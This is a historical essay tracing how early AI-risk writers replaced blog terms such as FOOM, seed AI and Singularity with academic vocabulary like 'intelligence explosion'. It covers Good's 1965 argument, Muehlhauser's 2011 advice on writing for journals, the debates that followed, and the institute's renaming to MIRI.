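# How early AI risk writers renamed FOOM, seed AI and unFriendly AI for academic readers

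## The blog words, the academic words and the people who used both

Between about 2001 and 2014, a small group of writers tried to convince academics that advanced artificial intelligence could endanger everybody. They had worked out many of their arguments on mailing lists and blogs, using their own terms, such as "FOOM", "seed AI", "hard takeoff" and "unFriendly AI". As they moved into journals, technical reports and a university-press book, they changed many of these terms. They replaced "FOOM", the blog word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly and pulls far ahead of everyone else, with "intelligence explosion", a phrase that a British statistician had used in print in 1965.

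Some of the academic words were older than the blogs, others came straight from the blogs, and several of the people who published in journals also posted on the blogs. The renaming was therefore only partly a matter of outsiders adopting respectable words.

### Good's argument of 1965

The statistician was I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument for what would happen next has three steps:

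1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything again. The last claim held only if the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

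The first step is a definition, so a reader can accept it without believing that anyone will ever build the machine. Good thought somebody probably would within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

Good's argument is weakest after the third step. A machine that designs something better than itself does not necessarily start a runaway process, because the next improvement may be smaller. Suppose each new machine improves on its designer by half as much as that designer improved on its own predecessor. The machines keep getting better forever, but the total gain never exceeds twice the first one. To get an explosion, Good also needed to assume that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers later named this premise the "proportionality thesis". The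 AI researcher Igor Aleksander rejected it. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue of replies to Chalmers, reports Aleksander's view that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design. The question was still open a year later, when Yudkowsky (2013) remarked in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people had gone on to question the explosion Good considered "unquestionable".

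Good had written about these ideas before his 1965 paper. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, guessed that a machine would cross the threshold from inferior to superior when it "could do its own programming". Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, described machines designing better machines until an "explosion" occurred. He thought the result might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". So by 1959 one academic had written about the self-improving program, the explosion and the worry about a machine's goals. His famous 1965 passage gives no timetable, though, and leaves unclear whether the explosion happens inside one machine or across a whole economy. Much of the later blog vocabulary was meant to specify those two things.

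### Who was writing, and where

Few academics pursued Good's idea. Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. In a passage that Awret quotes, he called Good an eminent academic whose article went largely unappreciated, and said that most discussion since then had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by an independent nonprofit. He suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off, which he thought was a shame.

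The nonprofit was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who attended neither high school nor college, founded it. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the institute to July 2000 and the first email on Yudkowsky's mailing list, SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), to 6 February of that year. An early member recalls in *My recollection of how this all got started* that SL4 split off from an older list called Extropians because Yudkowsky thought most people could not reason coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they knew. People writing for readers selected this way had little need for words that would reassure strangers.

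Robin Hanson had a more conventional position, as an economist at George Mason University and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had also been an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to Reason's *Robin Hanson*. In November 2006 he started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about mistakes in reasoning, and he and Yudkowsky became its main writers. The two debated FOOM there in late 2008. Hanson thought it much less likely than Yudkowsky did, as he recalled years later in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a separate community blog seeded with his old posts, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

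The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, sponsored the blog Overcoming Bias. One of the blog's earliest surviving snapshots lists Bostrom among its 21 contributors. Oxford University Press published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. In 2008 the same press had published a volume on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited, with two chapters by Yudkowsky, who also wrote for the blog.

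Luke Muehlhauser came to the subject later than the others, joined the Singularity Institute and eventually ran it. A chapter he wrote with a colleague, Anna Salamon, is a fair example of the new academic style. A blog post might have linked to other blog posts, but Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) cited Turing, von Neumann, Good and Marvin Minsky, with Yudkowsky further down the same list.

"Blog" and "academic" describe where a text was published better than they describe who wrote it. Hanson and Bostrom held university posts and also blogged, while Yudkowsky, who had no degree, also wrote book chapters. When one of them changed a word, he was often replacing a term he had used himself.

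### The pairs of words

The table pairs each forum word with the word or words that replaced it. In the third pair, "takeoff" means the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level.

| Pair | Word | Meaning | First known date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Singularity | The point at which machines smarter than people make old ways of predicting the future useless; loosely, any enormous technological speed-up | 1983 (Vernor Vinge); 1958 in a looser sense |
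| 1 | Intelligence explosion | Machines design better machines until human intelligence is far behind | 1965 (Good) |
| 2 | FOOM | An AI improves its own abilities very quickly and pulls far ahead of everyone else | 19 November 2008 (Hanson) |
| 2 | Intelligence explosion | As in pair 1 | 1965 (Good) |
| 3 | Hard takeoff | A sudden takeoff, often also assumed to be discontinuous and to happen within one project | Unknown; a colloquial term by 2013 |
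| 3 | Fast takeoff | A takeoff that lasts minutes, hours or days | 2014 (Bostrom) |
| 4 | Seed AI | A first AI designed to understand and improve its own design | 2007 in print (Yudkowsky) |
| 4 | Recursive self-improvement | An AI improves itself or its successor, and each improvement helps to make the next | 2007 in print (Yudkowsky) |
| 5 | UnFriendly AI | AI whose final goals and behaviour are not benevolent to humans | Unknown; "Friendly AI" in print by 2008 |
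| 5 | Uncontrolled AI | AI that people cannot correct or stop | Unknown; Good wrote of keeping a machine "under control" in 1965 |
| 5 | Misaligned AI | AI whose goals differ from the ones people meant it to have | Unknown |

The words may be older than these dates, especially the forum words. The date for FOOM comes from a commenter in the forum thread *Anti-foom stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing*, who had found nothing earlier than a post by Hanson and was not sure whether Yudkowsky coined the word. If that date holds, the earliest known user of FOOM, the best-known blog word, is Hanson, who argued against the idea. The origin of "singularity" is less clear. Awret credits Vinge, a science-fiction writer, with introducing it in an opinion article, but the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had reported in 1958 that von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity".

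Lists built from publications have a similar problem, because a term can first appear in them well after its first use. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) is a useful reference that sets out six decades of these terms in order of publication, but it has "fast takeoff" only under Paul Christiano in 2018, four years after Bostrom's book.

### Where the replacements came from

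The term "intelligence explosion" came from an older scientific text by Good, published more than forty years before "foom" appeared on Overcoming Bias. The phrase had never been entirely forgotten, and *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quoted the whole passage containing it. Writers who used it could cite a statistician who had worked in early computing rather than a blog, as they would for FOOM.

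"Recursive self-improvement" is a plainer term than "seed AI", and the forum writers were already using it. Cunningham quotes a definition from Yudkowsky's 2007 chapter in which a seed AI is built for understanding itself, modifying itself and "recursive self-improvement". That part of the definition stayed in use after the label "seed AI" was dropped, so the surviving "academic" term owes as much to Yudkowsky as the lost one does.

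Other replacements came from another field. Yudkowsky took "microeconomics" and "returns on investment" from economics for his 2013 report, reasoning that economists already study agents who invest resources to gain more. Economists also have methods for arguing about returns, and borrowing their term invites them to apply those methods.

Some cases are mixed. "Control" is Good's word and also ordinary English, and a writer in 2012 could have picked it up from either.

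### Credibility, precision and provenance

Did the new words do any good? It depends on what one wanted from them, and three different things are worth measuring.

An argument has credibility here to the extent that journals and university presses publish it, scholars outside the original circle respond to it, and those scholars keep using its terms. Cunningham finds that most terms coined in this area are never used again, with "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "recursive self-improvement" among the few that spread. It would be a mistake, though, to credit the new wording with everything that followed it. Chalmers was a famous philosopher before he wrote on this subject, and a journal might well have published him even if he had written about "FOOM". Unusual vocabulary didn't always prevent publication either. Springer published Yudkowsky's writing on "seed AI" in 2007, although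 in a volume for readers who already took general AI seriously.

A word is precise to the extent that readers can tell from it what somebody is claiming and what would prove the claim false. The blog words vary in precision. The foreword to the collected debate of Hanson and Yudkowsky explains "foom" as AIs improving their own capabilities very quickly. The introductory site AISafety.info treats FOOM as roughly a synonym of hard takeoff, but says that a hard takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement. The AI has to do the improving under the first definition, while human engineers could do it under the second. Two people could therefore agree that FOOM is likely while expecting quite different events. A replacement term is more precise if it makes them notice this difference, but not if it is only a politer word for both meanings.

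Provenance is the record of where a term or an argument came from and who made it first. That record can be damaged even when writers cite carefully. Vinge quoted Good's paragraph in full in 1993, including the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Awret in 2012 and Yudkowsky in 2013 both ended the quotation just before that condition. All three credit Good correctly, but a reader who knew him only from the shorter quotations would think he had no worries about control. A new word can also damage the record, less visibly. If an author replaces a blog term with an older scientific one and cites only the older source, the people who developed the argument in between go uncited.

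These measures can conflict. Citing I. J. Good may get academics to consider a claim but make the claim less clear, while academics may ignore an exact term that everyone traces to one blogger.

### Timeline, 1965 to 2014

- **1965:** Good publishes his argument for an "intelligence explosion" in *Advances in Computers*.
- **1983:** Vinge uses "singularity" in an opinion article.
- **1993:** Vinge's essay on the coming Singularity quotes Good's paragraph in full.
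- **November 1996:** Yudkowsky writes the first version of "Staring into the Singularity".
- **February 2000:** The SL4 mailing list opens.
- **July 2000:** Yudkowsky's institute begins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
- **November 2006:** Hanson starts Overcoming Bias.
- **2007:** Yudkowsky's definition of "seed AI" appears in a Springer volume.
- **November–December 2008:** Hanson and Yudkowsky debate FOOM on Overcoming Bias.
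- **February 2009:** Yudkowsky starts LessWrong.
- **2010:** Chalmers publishes his analysis of the singularity.
- **2012:** The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* prints replies to Chalmers, and Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter appears.
- **2013:** The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI. On 29 April MIRI (2013) announces Yudkowsky's 93-page report on intelligence explosion microeconomics.
- **2014:** Oxford University Press publishes Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

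## The 2011 advice to write in the language of journals

In March 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who was not yet an intern at the Singularity Institute, posted *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* on LessWrong. He had recently quit an IT job to write about Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for AI that is benevolent to humans. By his own estimate he had read about 80% of the academic literature on building ethical machines, and he thought that on the most important issues it was still behind where Yudkowsky had been by about 2001. He suspected this was partly because the institute had published nothing in an established peer-reviewed journal in its ten years.

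Muehlhauser had never published in a philosophy journal either. He admitted this, and said he was passing on what published authors advised. He expected five gains:

1. **Donors.** Many donors know the difference between a conference paper and a journal article, and would value the institute more if it published in journals.
2. **Academic credibility.** The institute's views would look less like those of a cult.
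3. **Fewer repeated questions.** People kept asking why one couldn't simply program an AI to maximise human happiness. A short, well-cited article could answer them, whereas the existing answer was spread over dozens of interlinked blog posts in an unfamiliar vocabulary.
4. **Outside help.** Able researchers might make progress on the problem. Muehlhauser named Gert-Jan Lokhorst, who was interested in these issues but had perhaps never heard of Yudkowsky.
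5. **Criticism.** Some of the objections would be valid, and the institute could correct its views.

Muehlhauser added the fifth gain, criticism, to the post at the suggestion of a commenter who thought it should be the main purpose of any publication. When Muehlhauser listed his reasons again nine months later, he gave only the first four.

The first two gains could come from a journal's name alone. The other three depend much more on wording, because readers have to understand the argument.

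### The rule about new terms

Muehlhauser's post covers prose style, citation, the choice of journal and vocabulary. On vocabulary, he wrote that an author may recommend a new term, but must first place the argument among the terms that already exist. If the existing language is adequate, the author should adopt it. Otherwise, the author should still state the argument in that language, explain what is wrong with the language, and only then switch to the new term.

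Writing in the language of journals takes a lot of work, because an author has to find the existing terms first. Somebody writing about how complicated human wishes are should know that scientists study pleasure and desire under the name "affective neuroscience", and that Kent Berridge is one of the leading researchers. The research is hard to find without that name. Muehlhauser thought one advantage of people familiar with philosophy was that they knew what to look for, even if they were no cleverer than anyone else. He suggested that people with brilliant ideas and no patience for reading find a co-author who enjoyed it.

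### Rewriting "Coherent Extrapolated Volition"

Muehlhauser's worked example was "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (CEV), a 2004 paper in which Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want under better conditions, rather than on what people want now. Yudkowsky had not written it for a journal, and Muehlhauser said he wasn't criticising it. He imagined that it was 2004 and that he and Yudkowsky were writing a journal version together.

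The two authors would first have to name their subject, which was how to design an AI's goals so that it behaves ethically. Academics had not yet settled on "machine ethics", and "artificial morality", "computational ethics" and Yudkowsky's "friendly AI" were also in use. Only about two dozen works on the subject existed, so they could cite that literature, pick the terms they preferred and define them.

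They would then do the same for each of the paper's own terms:

| Yudkowsky's word | What Muehlhauser would have written |
|---|---|
| Volition | Informed desire, or what a person would want if fully informed |
| Extrapolation (first use) | Correcting a mistaken means to an end that stays the same |
| Extrapolation (second use) | Changing what a person desires as an end |
| Spread | Uncertainty |
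| Muddle | Inconsistency or incoherence |

Yudkowsky had explained "volition" with a story about two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You choose box A because you guess that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, your decision is for box A and your volition is for box B. Philosophers already had a large, precise literature on what people would want if they knew all the facts, and Muehlhauser saw no good reason to add another word to it.

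Muehlhauser had more trouble with "extrapolation". A philosopher would say that in the box story you desire the diamond as an end and box A only as a means. If somebody corrects your mistake about the boxes, you still want the diamond. But Yudkowsky also used "extrapolation" for his main proposal, which concerns what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster" and "had grown up farther together". People who had grown up differently might not care about diamonds at all, in which case the end itself has changed. Muehlhauser cited work on how this can happen in a brain, where reward signals may strengthen certain pathways until a person wants for its own sake what used to be only a means.

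These two kinds of extrapolation need different justifications. Suppose a man is about to drink from a bottle that he thinks contains water, but it contains poison. A machine that knocks the bottle out of his hand is serving a desire he already has, and he will agree once he reads the label. Now suppose the same man likes living alone, but would have preferred company if he had grown up in another town. A machine that fills his house with guests is serving a desire he doesn't have. Anyone defending the machine must explain why preferences he might have had should override his actual ones, and why that town matters rather than some other one. When one word covers both cases, a reader can accept the first without noticing that they are also being asked to accept the second.

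This translation made the argument more precise and exposed a gap that the original wording had hidden. Muehlhauser said in the comments that he had tried to read the paper a few times and given up because things like this confused him. According to him, Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was useful and had left it out only because the paper didn't go deep enough into the problems of implementing CEV. If that is right, the vocabulary had not confused Yudkowsky himself.

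Using philosophers' terms also makes their objections easier to find. Muehlhauser pointed out that an academic would recognise CEV as an "idealized preference" theory of value, see that Yudkowsky had answered none of the many published objections to such theories, and perhaps stop reading. Another commenter quickly searched for those keywords and found that some of their own objections to Yudkowsky were already standard in philosophy.

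### What the philosophers' terms leave out

Muehlhauser thought the mainstream language was "just fine" for this paper. That seems too generous, even going by the passages that he quoted himself.

"Uncertainty" doesn't mean quite the same thing as "spread". People are usually uncertain about something that has an answer, such as which box a diamond is in. Yudkowsky's definition is limited to wishes where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges". It might diverge because several equally reasonable ways of imagining a wiser person lead to different wishes, and then there may be no single answer to discover. A reader who sees "uncertainty" will expect more information to help, but it might not.

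"Inconsistency" has a similar problem. It fits one person whose wishes contradict each other better than it fits many people whose individually consistent wishes conflict. Yudkowsky wanted to cover conflicts between people too, since he asked for wishes that "cohere rather than interfere".

"Informed desire" loses more of the original meaning than the other replacements. It describes what one person would want after learning the facts, while CEV is about what people would want after growing up further together. Yudkowsky also wanted our wishes to be extrapolated and interpreted as we would wish them to be. The phrase "what an agent would want if fully informed" doesn't specify who chooses how the agent is informed.

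None of this breaks Muehlhauser's rule, which allows a new term once the author has shown that the old ones are inadequate. In the comments, he gave a reason to expect the old terms to be inadequate when he called Yudkowsky's theory more ambitious than any other idealized preference theory he had ever seen, and probably more problematic as a result. A journal version that kept and defended some of Yudkowsky's terms would have been harder to write than one that replaced them all, but probably more accurate.

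### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in the comments under Muehlhauser's post. He conceded that CEV needed rewriting, as did many documents by "earlier Eliezers", but he objected to the journals. He asked readers whether they agreed that, after publishing an idea in a philosophy journal so that academics could talk about it without losing face, "you would have to write a separate essay" for anyone who actually wanted to understand it, including philosophers.

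A paper by the philosopher David Sobel provoked this. Muehlhauser had linked to it and considered it one of the major works on fully informed desire. Yudkowsky opened it hoping for useful details about how to construe an extrapolated volition, and gave up after a couple of pages. Muehlhauser admitted that he wouldn't write a paper that way and said that Yudkowsky had been wise to stop. This is a problem for the advice, because the literature that was supposed to make the new word unnecessary did exist, but Yudkowsky, who most needed it, found it unreadable.

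Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that "philosophers are not the actual audience." He wanted to reach the general public and competent researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Rewriting the work in philosophical jargon might be an indirect way to reach them, but he warned against mistaking this for the goal. He also worried that if Friendly AI became an academic subject, people would gain prestige by writing papers that were hard to read. He thought any philosopher with something to contribute could "rewrite it in English".

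Muehlhauser replied that AGI researchers were the people who read *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and *Minds and Machines*, and that these journals used the language he was recommending. He also asked whether Bostrom's journal articles needed translating to be understood. Yudkowsky agreed that Bostrom writes clearly, which weakens the claim about the separate essay, because if Bostrom could be clear in a journal, others could too.

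The point about audience is stronger. Muehlhauser could show where people published on the subject, but he had no evidence that the people building AI systems read those journals. The institute was also short of writers. Yudkowsky said that only he and Carl Shulman, who also wrote papers for the institute, could do the writing, and he himself was busy with a book.

### The case against journals

Muehlhauser moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in April 2011, and within a month of the first post he had published *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He gave four reasons in a few lines:

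- Articles on websites, such as Yudkowsky's work and Bostrom's preprints, seemed to have had more attention and more good effect than articles in journals.
- Journal articles take a lot of time, money and expertise.
- Authors must get past reviewers' biases and the journals' dislike of novelty.
- It is easier to collaborate with established academics, and influence them, than to become one.

A reader asked whether he would argue for this as fully as he had argued for the opposite. He said he probably wouldn't.

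Most commenters who responded defended journals. One noted that Bostrom's preprints had presumably later appeared in journals, so they hardly showed that an author could do without journals. JoshuaZ, a mathematician, said that people in his field were more likely to look at a preprint if a major journal had accepted it, although the effect wasn't strong. Another commenter thought that reviewers' criticisms turn a pretty good paper into a really good one. The same commenter said reviewers also stop authors from making unreasonable claims or reviewing earlier work selectively, which readers outside the specialty can't easily check.

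The best evidence for Muehlhauser's position came from a commenter who disagreed with him and favoured publishing in journals. The commenter had just read a dissertation from Rutgers, then ranked second in the world for philosophy. The dissertation named as its three inspirations a book by John Stuart Mill, a book by John Rawls, and Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI" (2001), which it discussed at greater length than the other two. So at least one philosophy student had found Yudkowsky's work without a journal's help and taken it seriously.

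Several people also argued about the mathematician Grigori Perelman, who proved the famous Poincaré conjecture in papers he only posted online. One of them asked whether anyone would have noticed if Perelman had been "some guy" with no reputation. The same question applies to Muehlhauser's own examples. Bostrom had a post at Oxford and Yudkowsky had spent a decade gathering readers, so their success online is weak evidence of how an unknown author would fare.

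### Speed against prestige

By December 2011 Muehlhauser was running the institute. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he answered a LessWrong user who had asked what he would do about the institute's perceived and actual lack of rigour, and explained why he had changed his mind. Two of his reasons were more specific than anything in the April post. He said that an author often does most of the work after a journal has accepted the article, spending dozens of hours adjusting sentences when the ideas are already on paper, and that publication takes between four months and two years. Academics who want tenure have to put up with this, but he thought it made little sense for people trying to solve hard problems quickly.

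He wanted the institute to publish more research, mostly as blog posts and working papers. He estimated that it had 30 to 40 papers "just waiting to be written", with the conceptual work already done. He would still turn a working paper into a journal article when that was cheap and quick. He was also glad when others published in journals, because the journals' prestige draws attention to neglected topics.

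The complaint about delay is now common. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, even veteran machine learning researchers have largely abandoned established journals for preprint servers, and AI safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant to spend time on papers at all.

Muehlhauser described the Polymath Project as a model of faster research. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers posted an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably solved a harder problem than the one he had set. Muehlhauser said the institute had already done something similar, though not quite as fast, when Yudkowsky posted open problems in decision theory and LessWrong readers worked on them.

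The Polymath Project is good evidence that researchers can do without journals, but not that they can do without a common language. The first people to comment, a mathematician in British Columbia, a schoolteacher in Arizona and a professor at UCLA, could join in within minutes of one another because they had all learned the same mathematical terms years before. Muehlhauser's case against journals rests on delay, reviewers and wasted hours, and none of these is a reason to write "volition" instead of "informed desire". An author can use the philosophers' terms in a working paper and put it online the same day. Muehlhauser had withdrawn his advice about where to publish, but nothing he said in December applied to his advice about words.

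### The 2012 argument over papers

The dispute started again in June 2012, when Alyssa Vance, another LessWrong member, posted a list of reasons why academic papers are a bad place to discuss ideas like these. Vance wrote that papers appear months or years late, that hardly anybody reads them, and that most people outside universities can't get hold of them. Vance also thought papers rarely persuade anyone of a philosophical argument, and that academia selects for conformity. In the exchange that followed, Vance said this conformity limits what authors can say and often forces them into awkward wording, and cited Muehlhauser's own March 2011 post as support. Vance also thought the conformity made academia a poor place to find recruits.

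Muehlhauser agreed with much of this. He accepted that academic conformity restricts what an author can say, but pointed out that the institute put only certain things into papers. Vance had also called academic moderation very strict and badly run, and Muehlhauser said this was only sometimes a problem. He and Bostrom had written an article for *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, and he thought the editors might reject it as too philosophical because it had no room to answer all the common objections. But with two book chapters, he had used the helpful comments, ignored the useless ones and published much better papers as a result. He also agreed that almost all discussion of Friendly AI took place on forums, on mailing lists and in person, and said this was true of every new area of research.

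Muehlhauser disagreed about recruitment, saying that several important people had come to the subject through papers by Yudkowsky and Bostrom. When Vance asked who they were, he named Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, who had both come through Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste", and said that he didn't yet have permission to share the other names. Two examples are limited evidence, especially because nobody in these arguments thought Bostrom's prose needed translating for academics.

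He added that he no longer agreed with either of his 2011 posts. He now thought that papers were of little use for producing new ideas, but valuable because they reached busy people who used peer review as a filter and because they showed that the institute could do serious research. Writing them also forced him to be clear and to give references that readers could check. By contrast, he said, a reader could interpret every other paragraph of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in five different ways.

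## From "Singularity" to "intelligence explosion"

The word "Singularity" in the Singularity Institute's name was also ambiguous. By 2012 people used it for at least three different ideas about the future, and the institute worked on only one of them. Muehlhauser publicly explained why he was considering dropping the word.

### Three schools of thought

Yudkowsky (2007) had already separated the three ideas in "Three Major Singularity Schools", an essay dated 30 September 2007 on MIRI's blog. He gave each school a "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

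| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will change faster than the past did | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict when particular technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will become far stranger | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future after that point is completely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
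| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make minds that are smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, until minds are vastly more powerful than human ones | I. J. Good and Yudkowsky |

The core claims support each other, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose somebody extends Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the computers of 2099. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, nobody can make that prediction, because it requires outguessing a mind smarter than any human. If the strong intelligence-explosion claim is true, the predicted progress is much too slow, because by then the minds doing the research will run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons.

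Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the three schools together into "Singularity paste". He was even more annoyed by a fourth meaning, which he thought people invented after reading a blog post about a newspaper article. In this version, the Singularity was a "geek religion" whose crazy nerds expected some unspecified huge event. He also rejected definitions that had no argument attached. An old Extropian FAQ defined the Singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down, and Yudkowsky asked what was supposed to follow from that.

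He compared the strong version of the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, which either keeps growing or dies out. If an AI makes 100 improvements to itself and each leads to 1.1 more on average, the next rounds bring 110, 121 and 133, and the growth continues until it reaches physical limits. If each leads to only 0.9 more, the rounds shrink. A reader can accept the core claim and still expect the improvements to die out.

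Yudkowsky wrote that in the strong version the cycle "goes FOOM". The copy on his website differs from the original, since it mentions MIRI, a name the institute adopted only in 2013. But if he used the word in 2007, that was more than a year before Hanson's post of 19 November 2008, the earliest use the LessWrong commenter had found. He would also have had both terms from the start, with "FOOM" describing the strong version of the "intelligence explosion".

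### Kurzweil's book

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected it around 2045. In *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, Muehlhauser (2012) wrote that because of the book's success, most people know "the singularity" as accelerating change. He said the word "used to mean" an intelligence explosion, the arrival of machine superintelligence, or a horizon beyond which people can't predict the future.

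This history is a bit too convenient. Yudkowsky said that the original meaning was Vinge's event horizon, not the intelligence explosion. Von Neumann's earlier remark about an "essential singularity" was about technological progress in general, so it is closer to Kurzweil's meaning than to the institute's. Kurzweil's meaning wasn't purely about curves. A reader of *FAI FAQ draft*, a LessWrong post that explained the three schools for a planned FAQ on Friendly AI, pointed out that Kurzweil gave AI a major part and made points about prediction close to Vinge's, and thought many versions of the Singularity were hybrids. Another reader said that Vinge's 1993 article never mentions event horizons.

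"Singularity" had no single settled meaning when Kurzweil adopted it. The Singularity Institute still had a problem, because people associated its name with his exponential curves. Yudkowsky eventually told readers of his website to "forget the word," writing that it had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and that the Singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's Law.

### The request for a new name

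In *Help! Name suggestions needed for Rationality-Inst!*, the institute had recently asked LessWrong readers to name a new organisation for teaching rationality, and one of them came up with "Center for Applied Rationality". On 19 June 2012 Muehlhauser asked readers for help with the institute's own name. He said the idea of changing it hadn't originally been his.

Muehlhauser's main evidence was a story about a potential supporter who found the institute's old website and wanted to know whether its mission was worth caring about. The man sent the institute's short summary to an AI researcher, who saw the word "Singularity" and, apparently without reading the summary, sent back a critique of Kurzweil's technology curves. The summary did not mention accelerating change, and the institute's researchers tended to be agnostic about Moore's Law. Muehlhauser also cited a friend in Britain who never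 used the word "Singularity" when talking about AI risk, because people there thought the accelerating-change version was "a bit mental".

He offered four names "without trying too hard", and the commenters found something wrong with most of them:

- Several people liked "The Center for AI Safety" because it described what the institute did.
- "The I.J. Good Institute" sounded prestigious to one commenter, but others said that their friends had never heard of Good, or that people would assume he had founded it.
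- "Beneficial Architectures Research" made people think of buildings and earthquake safety.
- "A.I. Impacts Research" sounded incomplete.

Readers added dozens more, including "Center for Slightly Less Probable Extinction", and argued about whether the name should contain the word "Friendly".

Some commenters wanted to keep the old name. One argued that people interested in accelerating change would naturally come across the institute, and that some of them were smart and already comfortable with weird ideas. The same commenter thought the brand was valuable and suggested moving the AI work to a new organisation, leaving the old one to run the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. Another replied that the institute depended on the Summit for much of its revenue. Somebody else thought a FOOM was a type of singularity. Muehlhauser admitted that "singularity" often meant an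 intelligence explosion in the technical literature, but he didn't think this was a strong reason to keep it in the name.

One commenter knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute out of hand because of its name. Another asked whether a better name would have changed that person's mind, since many of the institute's premises seemed more far-fetched than a singularity. Muehlhauser's stories can't answer that question, because they show that the word "singularity" put people off, but not that the argument would have persuaded them under another name.

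An easier fix was to add a sentence to the summary saying that the institute didn't mean Kurzweil's kind of singularity. That wouldn't have helped with the AI researcher, who apparently hadn't read the summary, and it might have made things worse with others. One commenter said that somebody who already associates "singularity" with technology curves may hear the distinction as "internal doctrinal squabbling" among people obsessed with those curves.

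### Selling the old name

Muehlhauser wrote in June that the institute almost certainly wouldn't change its name within a year. It did so a little over seven months later, because it had sold the old name. On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012), a Californian organisation that teaches business and government leaders about fast-moving technologies, announced that it was buying the Singularity Summit. The deal included the Singularity Institute brand and the singularity.org domain. Kurzweil, whom most people already associated with the word "Singularity", had co-founded both the university and the Summit and was the university's chancellor.

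In the announcement, Muehlhauser said that the meaning of "Singularity" had "broadened" since 2000, and that the institute would change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) gave "brand confusion" as the reason for the coming name change. It also said that most of the money would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team".

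At least one man confused the institute with Singularity University. After someone from the institute told him that the university had acquired the Summit, he wrote back to offer his product "now that you have acquired the Singularity Summit".

On 30 January 2013 the institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) again attributed the change to the agreement with the university, then explained the choice of name. In the institute's market research, researchers had said that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also recommended a very general name, like the Institute for Advanced Study or the Stanford AI Laboratory, because an organisation's activities can change. "MIRI" was also easy to spell and pronounce, and it suited the institute's shift towards technical research.

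The announcement didn't mention Kurzweil's curves. The institute may no longer have cared about them, but criticising his theories would also have been awkward weeks after it sold the brand to his university.

The institute acknowledged that some supporters might object that "MIRI" didn't describe its work in any detail, but it called this "a feature, not a bug". By replacing "Singularity" with "machine intelligence research", the institute stopped committing itself to a claim about the future that people could misunderstand.

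### New titles for old texts

Muehlhauser started a web book called "Facing the Singularity" in 2011 and later renamed it *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser, 2013). On the book's web page, he predicts that machines will surpass human levels of intelligence and ability this century, and he calls "this event" the "intelligence explosion". The older version called it "the Singularity".

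This change made the passage less accurate. Machines could surpass people because human engineers kept improving them, without any machine designing a better one. "Singularity" was vague enough to include that case, but "intelligence explosion" excludes it. Another edit to the same sentence worked better. The older version called the event the most important in Earth's history, and a reader asked whether that included the origin of life. The newer version replaces "Earth's history" with "our history".

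The new title suited academics better than it suited this book's readers. Another reader objected that "intelligence explosion" had no emotional appeal, while the book was partly an emotional story about how Muehlhauser came to the subject.

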